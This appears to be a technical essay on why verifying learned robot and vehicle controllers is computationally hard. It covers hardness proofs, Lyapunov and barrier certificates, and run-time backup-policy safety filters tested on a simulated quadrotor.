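NP-hardness relates running time to the total size of the problem, so it doesn't show whether the neurons, the layers or the inputs make verification slow. For a ReLU network, we can count the linear pieces. Each neuron in the first hidden layer outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a linear function on the other. With two inputs, the boundary is a line in the plane. The tenth line crosses at most nine earlier lines, which cut it into at most ten pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the tenth line adds at most ten regions. A layer of 64 neurons therefore creates at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions. With n inputs, the maximum is the number of ways to choose at most n of the 64 neurons.

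| State dimension (n) | Most regions with 64 neurons | Time at 1,000 regions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 679,121 | 11 minutes |
| 6 | about 83 million | 23 hours |
| 10 | about 184 billion | nearly 6 years |

Doubling the width to 128 neurons roughly quadruples the number of regions for n = 2 but multiplies it by 68 for n = 6. The network is linear within each region, so solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that takes polynomial time, finds the worst output there. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general bound on the order of w^(Hn) regions for a network with H hidden layers of width w. Verifying the network by checking every region takes time on the order of this bound multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Adding a second hidden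 layer doubles the exponent.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid visiting every region. Parameterised complexity is about whether the dimension n must appear in the exponent of the network's size w, or whether it can appear in a separate factor. A running time of 2ⁿ · w is also exponential in n, but for n = 10 and w = 64 it comes to 65,536 steps, while wⁿ is more than a billion billion. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm with a running time like 2ⁿ · w, where any function of n can replace 2ⁿ.

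Froese and colleagues prove that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension n, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. They also use the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving SAT with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent in the running time of any verification algorithm must grow in proportion to n, so enumerating the regions is essentially optimal.

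Their proof starts from the problem of picking one node of each colour from a graph with k colours, so that every two picked nodes are connected. The obvious method tries about Nᵏ combinations for N nodes, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no method makes the exponent grow more slowly than k. Froese and colleagues turn this graph into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, one for each colour. They number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. Three neurons per node produce a narrow spike of height 1 where the input for its colour equals the node's number. Three neurons per edge produce a ridge of height 1 where two inputs add up to the sum of the edge's two node numbers, and because every sum is unique, each ridge identifies a single edge.

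The output is the total height of all spikes and ridges. With three colours, it reaches 6 (three spikes and three ridges) if the graph contains the desired triple and never exceeds 5 otherwise, so proving the bound of 5 rules out the triple. The graph can be arbitrarily large while the number of inputs stays at three, so a verifier with a much smaller exponent would also find such groups of nodes faster than the hypothesis allows.

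Not every question about a network with n inputs scales with n the way verification does. Froese and colleagues recall that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two inputs to the same output is fixed-parameter tractable. It takes (n + 1)ⁿ steps times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on n.

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the theorem is encouraging, because w^(Hn) is then a polynomial in the width. This fits the pattern that proofs exist mostly for systems with few variables. But having few inputs is not enough, because Froese and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers may grow, deciding whether a network ever produces a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input. This matters for camera-based control, where a perception surrogate, such as Cai and colleagues' image generator for the braking car, replaces a thousand pixels with a handful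 of inputs but adds its own layers to the network that the verifier has to analyse.

Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard and, under the same assumption, not fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension.

### Hardness in the equations of motion

In the results so far, the difficulty comes from the network, which a designer can replace. In other results, it comes from the system under control, which the designer usually has to accept.

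Clark (2022), in *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, considers systems whose dynamics f and g are polynomials, and a set described by polynomials such as B(x) ≥ 0. The task is to decide whether, at every point on the edge of the set, some admissible control keeps the system from leaving. Clark proves that this is NP-hard by starting from another NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial r in n variables, of degree four or more, is non-negative everywhere. The reduction has four steps:

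1. Add a variable y and define B = y · r(x₁, …, xₙ).
2. Choose dynamics in which x₁ to xₙ stand still, y grows at rate 1, and the control has no effect.
3. Only y moves, so B changes at the rate r(x₁, …, xₙ).
4. Every combination of x₁ to xₙ occurs on the edge of the set, with y = 0. The barrier condition therefore holds on the whole edge exactly if r is never negative.

A fast verifier for such functions would thus decide whether r is non-negative. The reduction has a technical gap, because Clark restricts the problem to sets where the slope of B is never zero on the edge. Here the slope is zero wherever y and r are both zero, and such points exist for any polynomial r that changes sign. We can close the gap by setting B = y and letting y change at the rate r. The edge is then the flat surface y = 0, the slope of B is 1 everywhere, and the system stays in the set from every starting state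 if and only if r is never negative.

In both versions the control does nothing, and no engineer would build such a machine. Deciding whether a system is stable, meaning that it returns to its resting point after a disturbance, is closer to a real problem. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (Ahmadi, 2011) proves that this is strongly NP-hard for systems whose equations contain only terms of degree three. Strongly NP-hard means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

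The proof first turns a variant of SAT into the question of whether a polynomial p with only fourth-degree terms is positive everywhere except at the origin. It then turns that question into one about the stability of a cubic system that always moves in the direction in which p falls fastest. If p is positive away from the origin, p keeps falling as the state approaches the origin, so the system is stable. If p is zero or negative at some other point, a trajectory that starts there either stays there or moves to negative values of p. It can never reach the origin, where p = 0, because p cannot rise along a trajectory.

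One could avoid a hard instance of Clark's problem by choosing a different set, because the set is part of the input. Ahmadi's problem takes only the system as input, so if it is hard to decide, no choice of certificate makes it easy in general.

The usual certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. As with a barrier function, checking one means verifying that its conditions hold at every state. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) claim in *Hyperlyve* that this check is co-NP-complete when the Lyapunov function is a ReLU network and the dynamics are smooth and nonlinear, but their two arguments cover different cases.

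The argument for hardness needs only quadratic dynamics. Within one linear region the slope of the network is constant, say 1 along each coordinate. Yarbrough and colleagues choose dynamics whose components add up to a given quadratic function, so the network's output changes at that rate. Murty and Kabadi proved that deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero within a region bounded by flat faces is NP-complete. The reduction omits a check that the constructed dynamics have their only resting point at the origin, as the problem statement requires.

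The other half, membership in co-NP, requires every violation to have short evidence. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that the violating state is such evidence, but this can fail for general smooth dynamics. If the rate of change is −(x² − 2)², for example, the condition fails for positive x only at the square root of 2, which has no finite decimal form. The completeness claim is therefore justified only for dynamics where short counterexamples always exist, as Murty and Kabadi's result ensures for quadratic functions.

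All of these theorems assume exact knowledge of the network and the system. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose weights are known only within tolerances. Checking whether some weights within the tolerances cause a fault is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds for arbitrarily tight tolerances, and even for networks without ReLU units, which linear programming can verify when the weights are exact. The problem is this hard because unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another. Unknown physical quantities, such as a robot's mass and the friction of its joints, can multiply in the same way.

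### From the worst case to a particular robot

The theorems so far are worst-case limits, so none of them rules out a safety proof for a particular robot. They also apply only to verifiers that must always return an answer, whereas a sound verifier may return "unknown" on hard cases.

High dimension doesn't imply hardness either. Ahmadi gives the example of deciding whether a quadratic function of n variables is non-negative for every possible input. This takes on the order of n³ steps, which for 1,000 variables is about a billion, or a few seconds at most on a computer. The problem becomes NP-hard if the question covers only inputs whose entries are all non-negative. So whether a statement about every point in a high-dimensional space is tractable to check depends on its structure, and a small change to the statement can remove that structure.

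SAT is the standard example of a hard problem that is often easy in practice. Solvers routinely settle formulas from chip design with hundreds of thousands of variables, although the worst-case theorem applies to them too. They succeed because these formulas share a helpful structure, which other formulas can lack. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs of claims such as "21 pigeons don't fit into 20 holes with one pigeon per hole" grow exponentially with the number of holes if they use only resolution, the form of reasoning that underlies most solvers. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor predictor of practical performance, and a method that handles huge problems can fail on tiny ones. The experience with SAT doesn't show that trained networks have the same helpful structure as chip designs.

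Unlike users of SAT solvers, designers of learned controllers can change the problem to make it easier. A neuron is stable on a region if its input has the same sign throughout that region. It then acts as a linear function there, so a verifier doesn't have to split it into cases. If only 15 neurons are unstable, a verifier has at most 32,768 combinations to consider, however large n is. Training can favour networks with few unstable neurons, so designers don't have to verify the worst network of a given size. But neurons are usually stable only on small regions, so a verifier may first have to divide the state space into many small boxes, and the number of boxes again grows exponentially with n.

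Another possibility is that hard networks depend on coincidences between their weights that training would never produce. Soltanalian tested this idea mathematically. An adversary chooses a network, then random noise slightly changes every weight and bias. If the hard cases depended on such coincidences, the noise would destroy them, and verification would be fast on average over the noise.

Soltanalian proves that adding slight random noise to a network's weights doesn't make verification fast in general, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few researchers believe. The proof uses formulas in which either all clauses can hold at once or at most nine in ten can. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The largest outputs of the corresponding networks differ between the cases by at least m/30, where m is the number of clauses. The total effect of the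 noise also grows in proportion to m, but with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on weights between −1 and 1, it is very likely to stay smaller than the gap.

This is a technical report by a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, so it needs independent checking. Soltanalian lists several cases in which verification could still be tractable, including a fixed number of inputs, a limited number of unstable neurons, special architectures, and safety margins that arise from training. The result therefore removes one reason for optimism, that generic weights make verification easy, without showing that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

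### Short proofs and AI systems that write them

Most of the difficulty so far could come from search. A verifier has to search a huge number of cases, and a brilliant mathematician or an AI system that writes proofs might find a shortcut. A separate conjecture in complexity theory concerns the length of proofs, and it applies even to a prover that never has to search.

If every safe network had a proof of safety whose length was at most polynomial in the size of the network, NP would equal co-NP. This holds for any formal proof system that never accepts a false statement and whose proofs a computer can check in time polynomial in their length. Such a proof would be short evidence that the network is safe, so verification would belong to NP. But verification is co-NP-complete, which means that every problem in co-NP reduces to it, so all of co-NP would then lie in NP and the two classes would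 be equal. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow established this link between proof length and the two classes in the 1970s.

If NP and co-NP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then every proof system has safe networks whose shortest proofs of safety grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. A better prover can't help with these networks, because even writing down the proof takes too long.

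The argument shows that such networks exist, but not that reinforcement learning produces them. Long proofs can become unavoidable only as the number of inputs or layers grows, because when both are fixed, a record of the calculation for each linear region is a proof of polynomial length. A prover that is also allowed to redesign the controller or the certificate can look for a version with a short proof.

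AI provers could help most where a short proof exists but is hard to find. Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, study systems that switch between several linear modes depending on the state. They use Lyapunov functions made of m linear pieces as certificates. Deciding whether such a function exists is NP-hard even for m = 2, but checking a proposed one takes two linear programs per state variable and one for each combination of a piece and a mode. Their example has two variables, four modes and four pieces, so the check takes 20 small linear programs. The check is the same whether an algorithm, an engineer or a language model proposes the function.

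A search can also fail because it is restricted to proofs of a certain form. The same example has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a prover limited to polynomials would search forever. Ahmadi also presents a stable system with polynomial equations that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Clark's method searches for an algebraic identity that proves the barrier condition. A theorem guarantees that such an identity exists whenever the condition holds, but sets no limit on the degree of its polynomials. In practice, one has to fix a maximum degree, so a failed search leaves open whether the system is safe.

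A new form of reasoning can make a proof much shorter. Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole claims have short proofs if resolution may also introduce abbreviations for combinations of variables. An AI system would have to find similar ideas for robots and vehicles to extend safety proofs to many more dimensions. The conjecture about NP and co-NP leaves open whether such ideas exist.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

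Berger and Sankaranarayanan recall that stability is undecidable for switched linear systems, which jump between several linear rules of motion. This means that no algorithm can correctly determine whether every such system is stable, even with unlimited time.

When the time horizon is unlimited, having few variables doesn't guarantee that a safety proof can be found. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed in 1994 that a system with two variables and a piecewise linear rule can simulate any computer program. The digits of the two variables store the program's memory, and each step shifts and changes a few digits. Deciding whether the system ever enters a forbidden region then amounts to deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. The construction isn't a realistic model of a robot, because it needs infinitely many exact digits and the slightest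 noise would break it.

If the number of steps is fixed, the problem becomes decidable again for piecewise linear systems, because the chained copies of the controller and the dynamics form a finite network. A barrier function can still prove that a particular system is safe for all time, since undecidability means only that no procedure finds a proof or a counterexample for every system.

Partial observation, where the controller doesn't see the full state, also makes verification harder. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that even with finitely many states, it is undecidable whether some controller can reach a goal with more than a given probability when time is unlimited. It is easier to verify that a system can be kept out of forbidden states entirely. The controller can track the set of states consistent with its observations and choose only actions that are safe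 for all of them. With N states there are 2ᴺ such sets, so an algorithm can in principle go through them all. For the car's grid of 10,000 cells, that number has more than 3,000 digits. If every observation reveals the exact state, each set contains a single state and the extra computation is unnecessary.

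## Learned certificates and guarantees computed while the system runs

The hardness theorems assume that the controller and certificate are given, but a designer can train both and keep retraining them until a verifier accepts them. This removes the time horizon from the problem, but the verifier still has to check every state. Another approach avoids that check by having the computer prove, before each command, that the system can still reach safety from its current state, instead of certifying a region in advance.

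### Training against a verifier

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, write out such a training loop for known systems that move in discrete steps. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. One network is the controller. Another is a candidate Lyapunov function V, the certificate for stability, whose value must fall at every step. The loop has four stages:

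1. Train the controller to imitate a linear controller, which standard formulas supply for small deviations from the resting point. Joint training from random weights often fails to converge.
2. Keep the controller fixed and train V on random states, with a penalty wherever V doesn't fall by a chosen margin.
3. Train both networks together. Every ten rounds, start from random states, move uphill to where V rises most in one step, and add the violations to the training data.
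4. Pass both networks to the verifier. If it finds violations, add those states to the data and go back to stage 3. Otherwise stop.

The uphill search in stage 3 is fast, but only stage 4 can produce a proof. The verifier divides the region into boxes and computes, for each box, an upper bound on the change in V over one step. If the bound is negative, V falls everywhere in the box. The verifier is sound, but it can reject a valid certificate if a bound is too loose.

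The verifier also has to show that the system stays in the region, because the proof doesn't hold outside it. Suppose every state in the region moves, in one step, to a state in a slightly larger region, and let c be the smallest value of V in the gap between the two. From a state in the region with V below c, the next state has a lower V, so it can't lie in the gap. The states in the region with V below c therefore form a set that the system never leaves. If all of them are safe, the stability certificate also proves safety.

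The verifier needs one copy of the controller and two of V, rather than a chained copy of the controller for each step, and the conclusion holds for any number of steps. However, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the state dimension, and the verifier has to go through them again after every round of retraining. The loop may also never end, because removing a violation in one place can create another elsewhere. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of learned certificates as an open problem for RL methods that use Lyapunov functions.

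Two further restrictions don't depend on dimension. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that checking a condition over an unbounded state space is undecidable when the equations contain functions such as the sine, so the verifier needs a bounded region. Near the resting point, the decrease in V shrinks to zero, and numerical verifiers can't confirm it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of that point, so they prove that the system gets close to the point but not that it settles there. Hu and colleagues cover the neighbourhood with a separate argument based on a linear approximation.

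For high dimensions, the most promising part of this work may be the conditions that the network's design guarantees, so that nobody has to verify them. One architecture that Ledesma Martin and Pauli test defines V(x) as half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network whose layers keep G(x) and G(0) at least μ times as far apart as x and 0, for a fixed μ > 0. V is then positive away from the resting point for any weights and any number of variables. Only the decrease condition still needs verifying, because it depends on how the system moves.

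### A guarantee for the current state

Backup control barrier functions make the invariance condition hold by construction too. Control theorists including Thomas Gurriet, Yuxiao Chen and Aaron Ames developed them around 2020, and Yun and colleagues build on them. The method needs a small base region that a known controller provably never leaves, and a backup policy that tries to bring the system there from elsewhere. The computer simulates the backup policy from the current state x for T seconds. Let h_S be a function that is non-negative in acceptable states, and h_B one that is non-negative in the base region. As in the recipe of Ames and colleagues, the barrier function is the worst value along a manoeuvre, here with an added condition at its end:

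h(x) = the smaller of (the lowest value of h_S during the simulation) and (the value of h_B at its end).

If h(x) ≥ 0, the backup policy takes the system from x to the base region without passing through an unacceptable state. The states with this property form a control-invariant set, because every later state on the simulated path also has the property, and the system can stay in the base region once it arrives. Nobody has to write the set down or check it with a verifier.

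A controller that always followed the backup policy would be safe but useless, so the method lets the controller do something else as long as the backup remains available. For the braking car, the backup policy is full braking at 8 metres per second squared, and the base region consists of the states in which the car stands still in front of the obstacle. If it brakes fully from distance s and speed v, its distance after t seconds is s − vt + 4t². Suppose the controller now wants a deceleration a. The general formula gives the constraint

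(8 − a) · t ≤ α · (s − vt + 4t²) for every t until the car stops,

where α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the car may use up its reserve. The left side is the rate at which the predicted distance at that future moment shrinks while the car brakes less than fully.

At 20 metres per second and 26 metres from the obstacle, full braking would stop the car after 2.5 seconds with one metre to spare. With α = 4 per second, the constraint is tightest at t = 2.5 seconds and requires a braking deceleration of at least 6.4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres, the car may still coast. The constraint at the stopping time is the same as the barrier condition for s − v²/16, so the simulation reproduces that condition without anyone having to know the formula.

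Full braking satisfies the constraint whenever the predicted distances are non-negative, since the left side is then zero. More generally, the backup policy's own command is always admissible inside the set. Ordinary barrier functions don't automatically guarantee that an admissible command exists. Kushwaha and Biron name feasibility as an open problem for methods that filter actions through barrier functions, because the system may reach a state where no command satisfies the filter's constraints.

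Another advantage of constraining the simulated path is that the constraint covers all the controls, including those that act indirectly. Tilting a quadrotor doesn't change its height at that instant, so a barrier condition on height alone places no constraint on the tilt. The simulated path does depend on the tilt, because tilting changes how the aircraft accelerates over the following second.

### The cost of one decision

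For each command, the computer simulates N short steps of the backup policy and calculates how the simulated path would shift if the current state changed slightly. It tracks these shifts with an n × n matrix of derivatives. Updating the matrix takes on the order of n³ multiplications per step, so the total grows as N · n³.

With n = 10 and N = 100, the simulation takes about 100,000 multiplications, whereas the grid needed 100 billion billion points. With 36 variables, it would take about 4.7 million multiplications, still few for a modern processor. Doubling the number of variables multiplies this part of the work by eight, but it squares the number of grid points. Yun and colleagues mention a variant, which they haven't yet used, that tracks only the directions in which the controls can push the system. Its number of multiplications grows as N · n² · (m + 1), where m is the number of controls.

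The computer then looks for the command closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies the constraints. This is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, with only m unknowns. A quadrotor with four controls and a ceiling has 110 constraints, of which 101 are for the simulated path, one is for the base region and eight are for the motor limits. Adding two walls raises the total to 312. On a single graphics processor, Yun and colleagues measured 0.62 milliseconds per decision with the ceiling alone and 0.82 with the walls. The quadrotor needs a new command every 20 milliseconds.

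The computation no longer grows exponentially with the state dimension because it covers only the states on one path. A longer simulation can enlarge the set of states from which the backup succeeds but never shrink it, and the computation grows in proportion to the simulation's length.

### Two training phases

Engineers usually design the backup policy by hand. Yun and colleagues' PS2-RL framework trains it with reinforcement learning, then uses reinforcement learning again for the task itself.

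In the first phase, the agent starts from many states and tries to reach the base region. If it arrives after k steps without passing through an unacceptable state, it scores βᵏ, where β is slightly below 1. Otherwise it scores zero. With β = 0.99, an arrival after 50 steps scores 0.61 and an arrival after 100 steps scores 0.37, so the agent learns to arrive safely and quickly. This policy needs no certificate. If training goes badly, simulations from more states fail and the safe set shrinks, but no unsafe state enters it.

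In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed while another policy learns the task. Every command the task policy proposes passes through the quadratic program, which Yun and colleagues build into the network as a final layer. The layer is differentiable, so training adjusts the policy based on the effects of the corrected commands. Their safety theorem holds for any task policy, trained or not, provided the system starts in a state from which the backup succeeds. They also prove that the corrected networks can approximate any policy in a given class that already satisfies the constraints.

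Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, three each for position and velocity and four for orientation. The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The reward depended only on tracking accuracy, so a policy that maximised it would hit the ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes with each trained policy.

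| Method | Episodes without violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
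| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The last two methods use a limit on expected cost, here set to zero. Model predictive shielding also simulates a recovery policy, but it switches abruptly between the task policy and the recovery policy, and the task policy is trained without these switches. CBF-RL filters commands with a barrier function, which in this task constrains only the thrust and so can't use the tilt to avoid the ceiling. Its large error therefore comes partly from the barrier function that Yun and colleagues chose for it, lacking a practical way to compute a better one for ten variables.

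The column of safe episodes is weak evidence for the guarantee, because on an easier lane-keeping task with three state variables, a policy trained with a high penalty also completed all its episodes safely, although nothing guarantees that it always will. Model predictive shielding, which has a theoretical guarantee, left the lane in 2.2 per cent of episodes. Yun and colleagues attribute this to rapid switching at the edge of the lane. The claim of safety rests on the theorem, and the experiments mainly show that the guarantee needn't ruin performance.

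They also tested the method with parts removed. Without the final layer, the trained quadrotor policy crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by 49 centimetres on average, because it had learned to rely on the layer's correction. A policy trained without any safety mechanism was safe in every episode once they added the layer, but the full method, which includes the layer during training, had tracking errors 41 to 45 per cent lower.

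### How ten-dimensional the quadrotor problem is

Avoiding the ceiling is easier than the count of ten state variables suggests. Four of them describe the orientation, but they always satisfy one equation, so only nine variables are independent. The horizontal position and velocity don't affect the height. The task also has no floor, so the backup policy can simply cut the thrust. The quadrotor then moves like a thrown ball and rises by at most v²/2g, where v is its upward speed and g the gravitational acceleration. If the height plus v²/2g is at most 3 metres, the quadrotor can avoid the ceiling forever. This condition defines a closed-form safe set in two variables, like the one for the braking car.

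PS2-RL doesn't rely on anyone noticing that a quadrotor can stay below the ceiling by falling, and its backup policy is more useful than falling because it returns the quadrotor to a hover. But keeping a system with ten state variables below one ceiling isn't by itself evidence that the method solves hard ten-dimensional safety problems.

The version with two walls, one metre to either side of the centre of the loop, is the stronger test. Seven independent variables matter here: height, vertical speed, position and speed between the walls, and three for orientation. That is one more than in the largest systems on which engineers have deployed the grid method. All 10,000 test episodes were safe, with a typical position error of 0.74 metres.

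In the lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues could compute the largest possible safe set on a grid and measure how much of it the learned backup policy recovers. With a three-second simulation, the recovered set covered 98.2 per cent of the safe grid points at one fixed speed. They considered such a grid intractable for the quadrotor, so they used 3,584 sampled states near the loop. The learned policy recovered from 84 per cent of these states and the hand-designed policy from 60 per cent. Some of the remaining 16 per cent may be states from which no controller could recover, but their number is unknown.

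### What the theorem assumes about the world

The safety theorem requires exact, deterministic equations of motion. If the model assumes that the car's brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared but they deliver only 7, the simulation predicts a stop from 20 metres per second in 25 metres when the car needs 28.6, so it no longer guarantees safety. Simulating the weakest plausible brakes solves this problem for the car. A quadrotor in gusty wind has no such obvious worst case, so the simulation would have to cover every path that the wind could cause. This would again require checking every state in a set, though the set would be a narrow tube around one path instead of the whole state space.

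Hu and colleagues handle unknown dynamics by assuming that the equations combine known functions with unknown coefficients, which they estimate from recorded data. When the data contain errors, the certificate must work for every set of coefficients consistent with the data. This protects against wrong coefficients but not against a missing function, such as an omitted type of friction. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work.

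They suggest that a differentiable simulator, a program that can also compute how its output changes with its input, could replace the equations. They note in the appendix that the constraints would then be linear approximations, and the guarantee wouldn't carry over directly. To address this, they propose adding safety margins or keeping commands close to those of the backup policy. Linear approximations may be poor for walking robots, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

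The theorem also assumes that the constraints hold at every moment of the simulated path, while the computer checks them every 0.02 seconds. For the ceiling, the possible error is small because the quadrotor's vertical acceleration can't exceed five times gravity. If two consecutive checkpoints lie below the ceiling, the path between them can rise above it by at most 2.5 millimetres. Lowering the ceiling by that amount in the calculation would keep the whole simulated path below the real ceiling.

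A subtler error comes from holding each command constant for 0.02 seconds. The constraint limits how fast the reserve shrinks at the start of that interval, but the rate changes before the next command. Yun and colleagues cite results that sufficiently frequent commands solve this problem for smooth systems, but the quadratic program in their appendix has no margin for this error or for the solver's tolerance. Their tests had no violations, which suggests that the errors are harmless in practice. A strict proof for the implemented controller would still have to include them. Neither margin requires a search through the state space, so adding them is unfinished engineering work whose difficulty does not grow exponentially with n.

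The last assumption is that the computer knows the current state exactly. If the car measures its distance to within a metre, it can subtract a metre and proceed as before. With ten variables, the most dangerous combination of errors is less obvious, and the simulation has to cover every possible combination. The size of the task policy's input doesn't affect the proof, because the theorem holds for any task policy, including one that reads a camera image with six million values. The safety layer, however, can't start a simulation from an image. It needs positions and speeds, either from another sensor or from a perception system with a guaranteed error bound. The section "Verifying controllers that see images" covers what it takes to get such a perception system.

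### The small region that still needs a certificate

The method needs a classical certificate only in the base region. Yun and colleagues construct this region around a state of rest, such as a hover. They approximate the equations there by linear ones, compute a linear controller, and take as the base region an ellipsoid on which a quadratic function V is below some limit c. On this ellipsoid, V must decrease under the true nonlinear equations, all states must be safe, and the controller's commands must stay within what the motors can deliver. They prove that these conditions hold for every sufficiently small c if the linear approximation can be stabilised.

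For the quadrotor, the paper sets c = 8. The appendix shows that the motors suffice up to about c = 12.4, and that the ellipsoid reaches a height of at most 2.49 metres, well below the ceiling. It does not report a calculation showing that V decreases under the nonlinear equations at c = 8. The theorem guarantees this decrease for some positive c but does not give an upper limit on c. The value 8 may well be fine, since the controller works in all the tests, but without that calculation the proof behind "provably safe" is incomplete.

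A verifier could supply this link, because the ellipsoid involves only seven variables and the controller is linear. For a system with many more variables, one could bound how far the true equations deviate from the linear ones and choose c accordingly. This takes only polynomial computation, but because the bound is pessimistic, the resulting region may be very small, and the backup policy would then have to steer more precisely to reach it.

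Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, report a case where a local certificate of this kind failed. Their agent chooses a command and how long to hold it, because fewer updates save computation and communication. A safety layer uses a linear model to predict one critical quantity, such as the tilt, one step ahead. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a precomputed linear controller takes over and updates at the shortest permitted interval.

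The certificate is a condition on a single n × n matrix, and checking it takes on the order of n³ operations. It holds exactly when, under the linear model, V never rises from one update to the next while the backup controller acts within its limits. The condition held for a pendulum with two state variables, a cart-pole with four and a quadrotor moving in a plane with six. It failed for a quadrotor moving in three dimensions with twelve state variables at the chosen shortest interval, about 0.04 seconds. Haroon and colleagues kept this system to see how the method behaves where the proof doesn't apply.

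The agent flew well in simulation, but this result comes without a proof. It held each command for 0.302 seconds on average, 94 per cent of the longest interval allowed, and the safety layer never intervened. A linear controller that updated at a fixed interval of 0.302 seconds crashed within two updates.

The failure shows little about dimension. Haroon and colleagues also prove that V decreases if the interval is short enough, for any number of variables, so a faster update rate would restore the certificate. They compute V for a controller that acts continuously, then check whether V still decreases at the chosen interval. Yun and colleagues instead compute V for their 0.02-second interval from the start, so it decreases under the linear model by construction. The same calculation is routine for twelve variables.

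Even where the certificate holds, it proves less than a backup simulation does. It guarantees that V won't rise while the backup controller is in charge, for the linear model and, by extension, for the nonlinear system within some distance of the resting point. The layer checks one quantity one step ahead and doesn't simulate whether the backup controller would recover from the state the agent is about to enter.

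### One state or every state

Complexity theory helps explain why checking the current state is so much easier. Safety for every input probably has no short proof in general, but one path to the base region is enough to show that a single state is safe. Anyone can check the path by simulating it, and its length grows only with the number of steps. Finding such a path may be hard, but that work happens in advance, during training, and a failed search reduces performance without making the system unsafe. Disturbances weaken this advantage because the evidence must then cover every way they could push the system.

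If the assumptions hold and the first simulation succeeds, the method proves that the system stays safe forever from the state it checked. The statistical guarantees that also scale to many dimensions hold only on average or allow rare failures.

Unlike a classical certificate, the guarantee does not describe where it applies. Yun and colleagues aim for safety from every starting state in a given set. Their theorem assumes that the backup policy succeeds from all of these states, and in the experiments they ensure this by simulating each candidate start and discarding those that fail. Proving it in advance for a whole region would again require a proof covering every state, with all the difficulties described in the earlier sections. Yun and colleagues can only estimate the size of the safe set from samples, as with the 84 per cent for the quadrotor.

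Whether this matters depends on the use. A drone that simulates its backup before take-off and stays on the ground if the simulation fails is unavailable but endangers no one. An aircraft manufacturer may have to show before the first flight that the controller can cope with every condition in the flight manual, and a list of successful samples isn't enough for that. Nor is it enough for a system that a collision or a gust can throw into a new state, because the safety layer may find no admissible command outside the set.

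Computation grows exponentially with n for methods that certify a region in advance, but a system with accurate equations, a measured state and a safe place to stop can avoid this growth. For such systems, the restriction to a few variables comes from the choice of method. This conclusion rests more on the theorem and the formula for the amount of computation than on the experiments, which stop at ten variables. No theorem guarantees the quality of the backup policy, and an experiment on a robot with 36 variables would test whether that policy still recovers from enough states to leave the task policy room to work.

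## What faster verifiers buy

A run-time check covers one state at a time, so a guarantee for a whole region in advance still requires a verifier. Newer verifiers finish some proofs hundreds of times faster than the tools researchers used a few years ago. The number of extra state variables this speedup allows depends on how fast the work grows with each one.

### Bounding two neurons

Suppose a network has one input x between −2 and 2, two neurons p = max(0, x + 1) and q = max(0, x), and output p − q + 0.5. If this output is the left-hand side of a barrier condition, a verifier has to show that it is never negative. Its true minimum is 0.5, which it takes for every x from −2 to −1.

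The simplest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Here p lies between 0 and 3 and q between 0 and 2, so the output is at least 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5. This bound is sound but useless, because it combines the smallest p with the largest q, which occur at opposite ends of the input range.

Linear bound propagation, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 under the name CROWN, keeps its bounds as functions of x by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. The line x/2 + 1 equals q at both ends of the range and is never below q in between. The line x + 1 is never above p. The output is therefore at least (x + 1) − (x/2 + 1) + 0.5 = x/2 + 0.5, which is smallest at x = −2, where it equals −0.5. This is better than −1.5 but still doesn't settle the question. The bound also depends on which lines are used, since zero is another valid lower line for p and would give −1.5 again.

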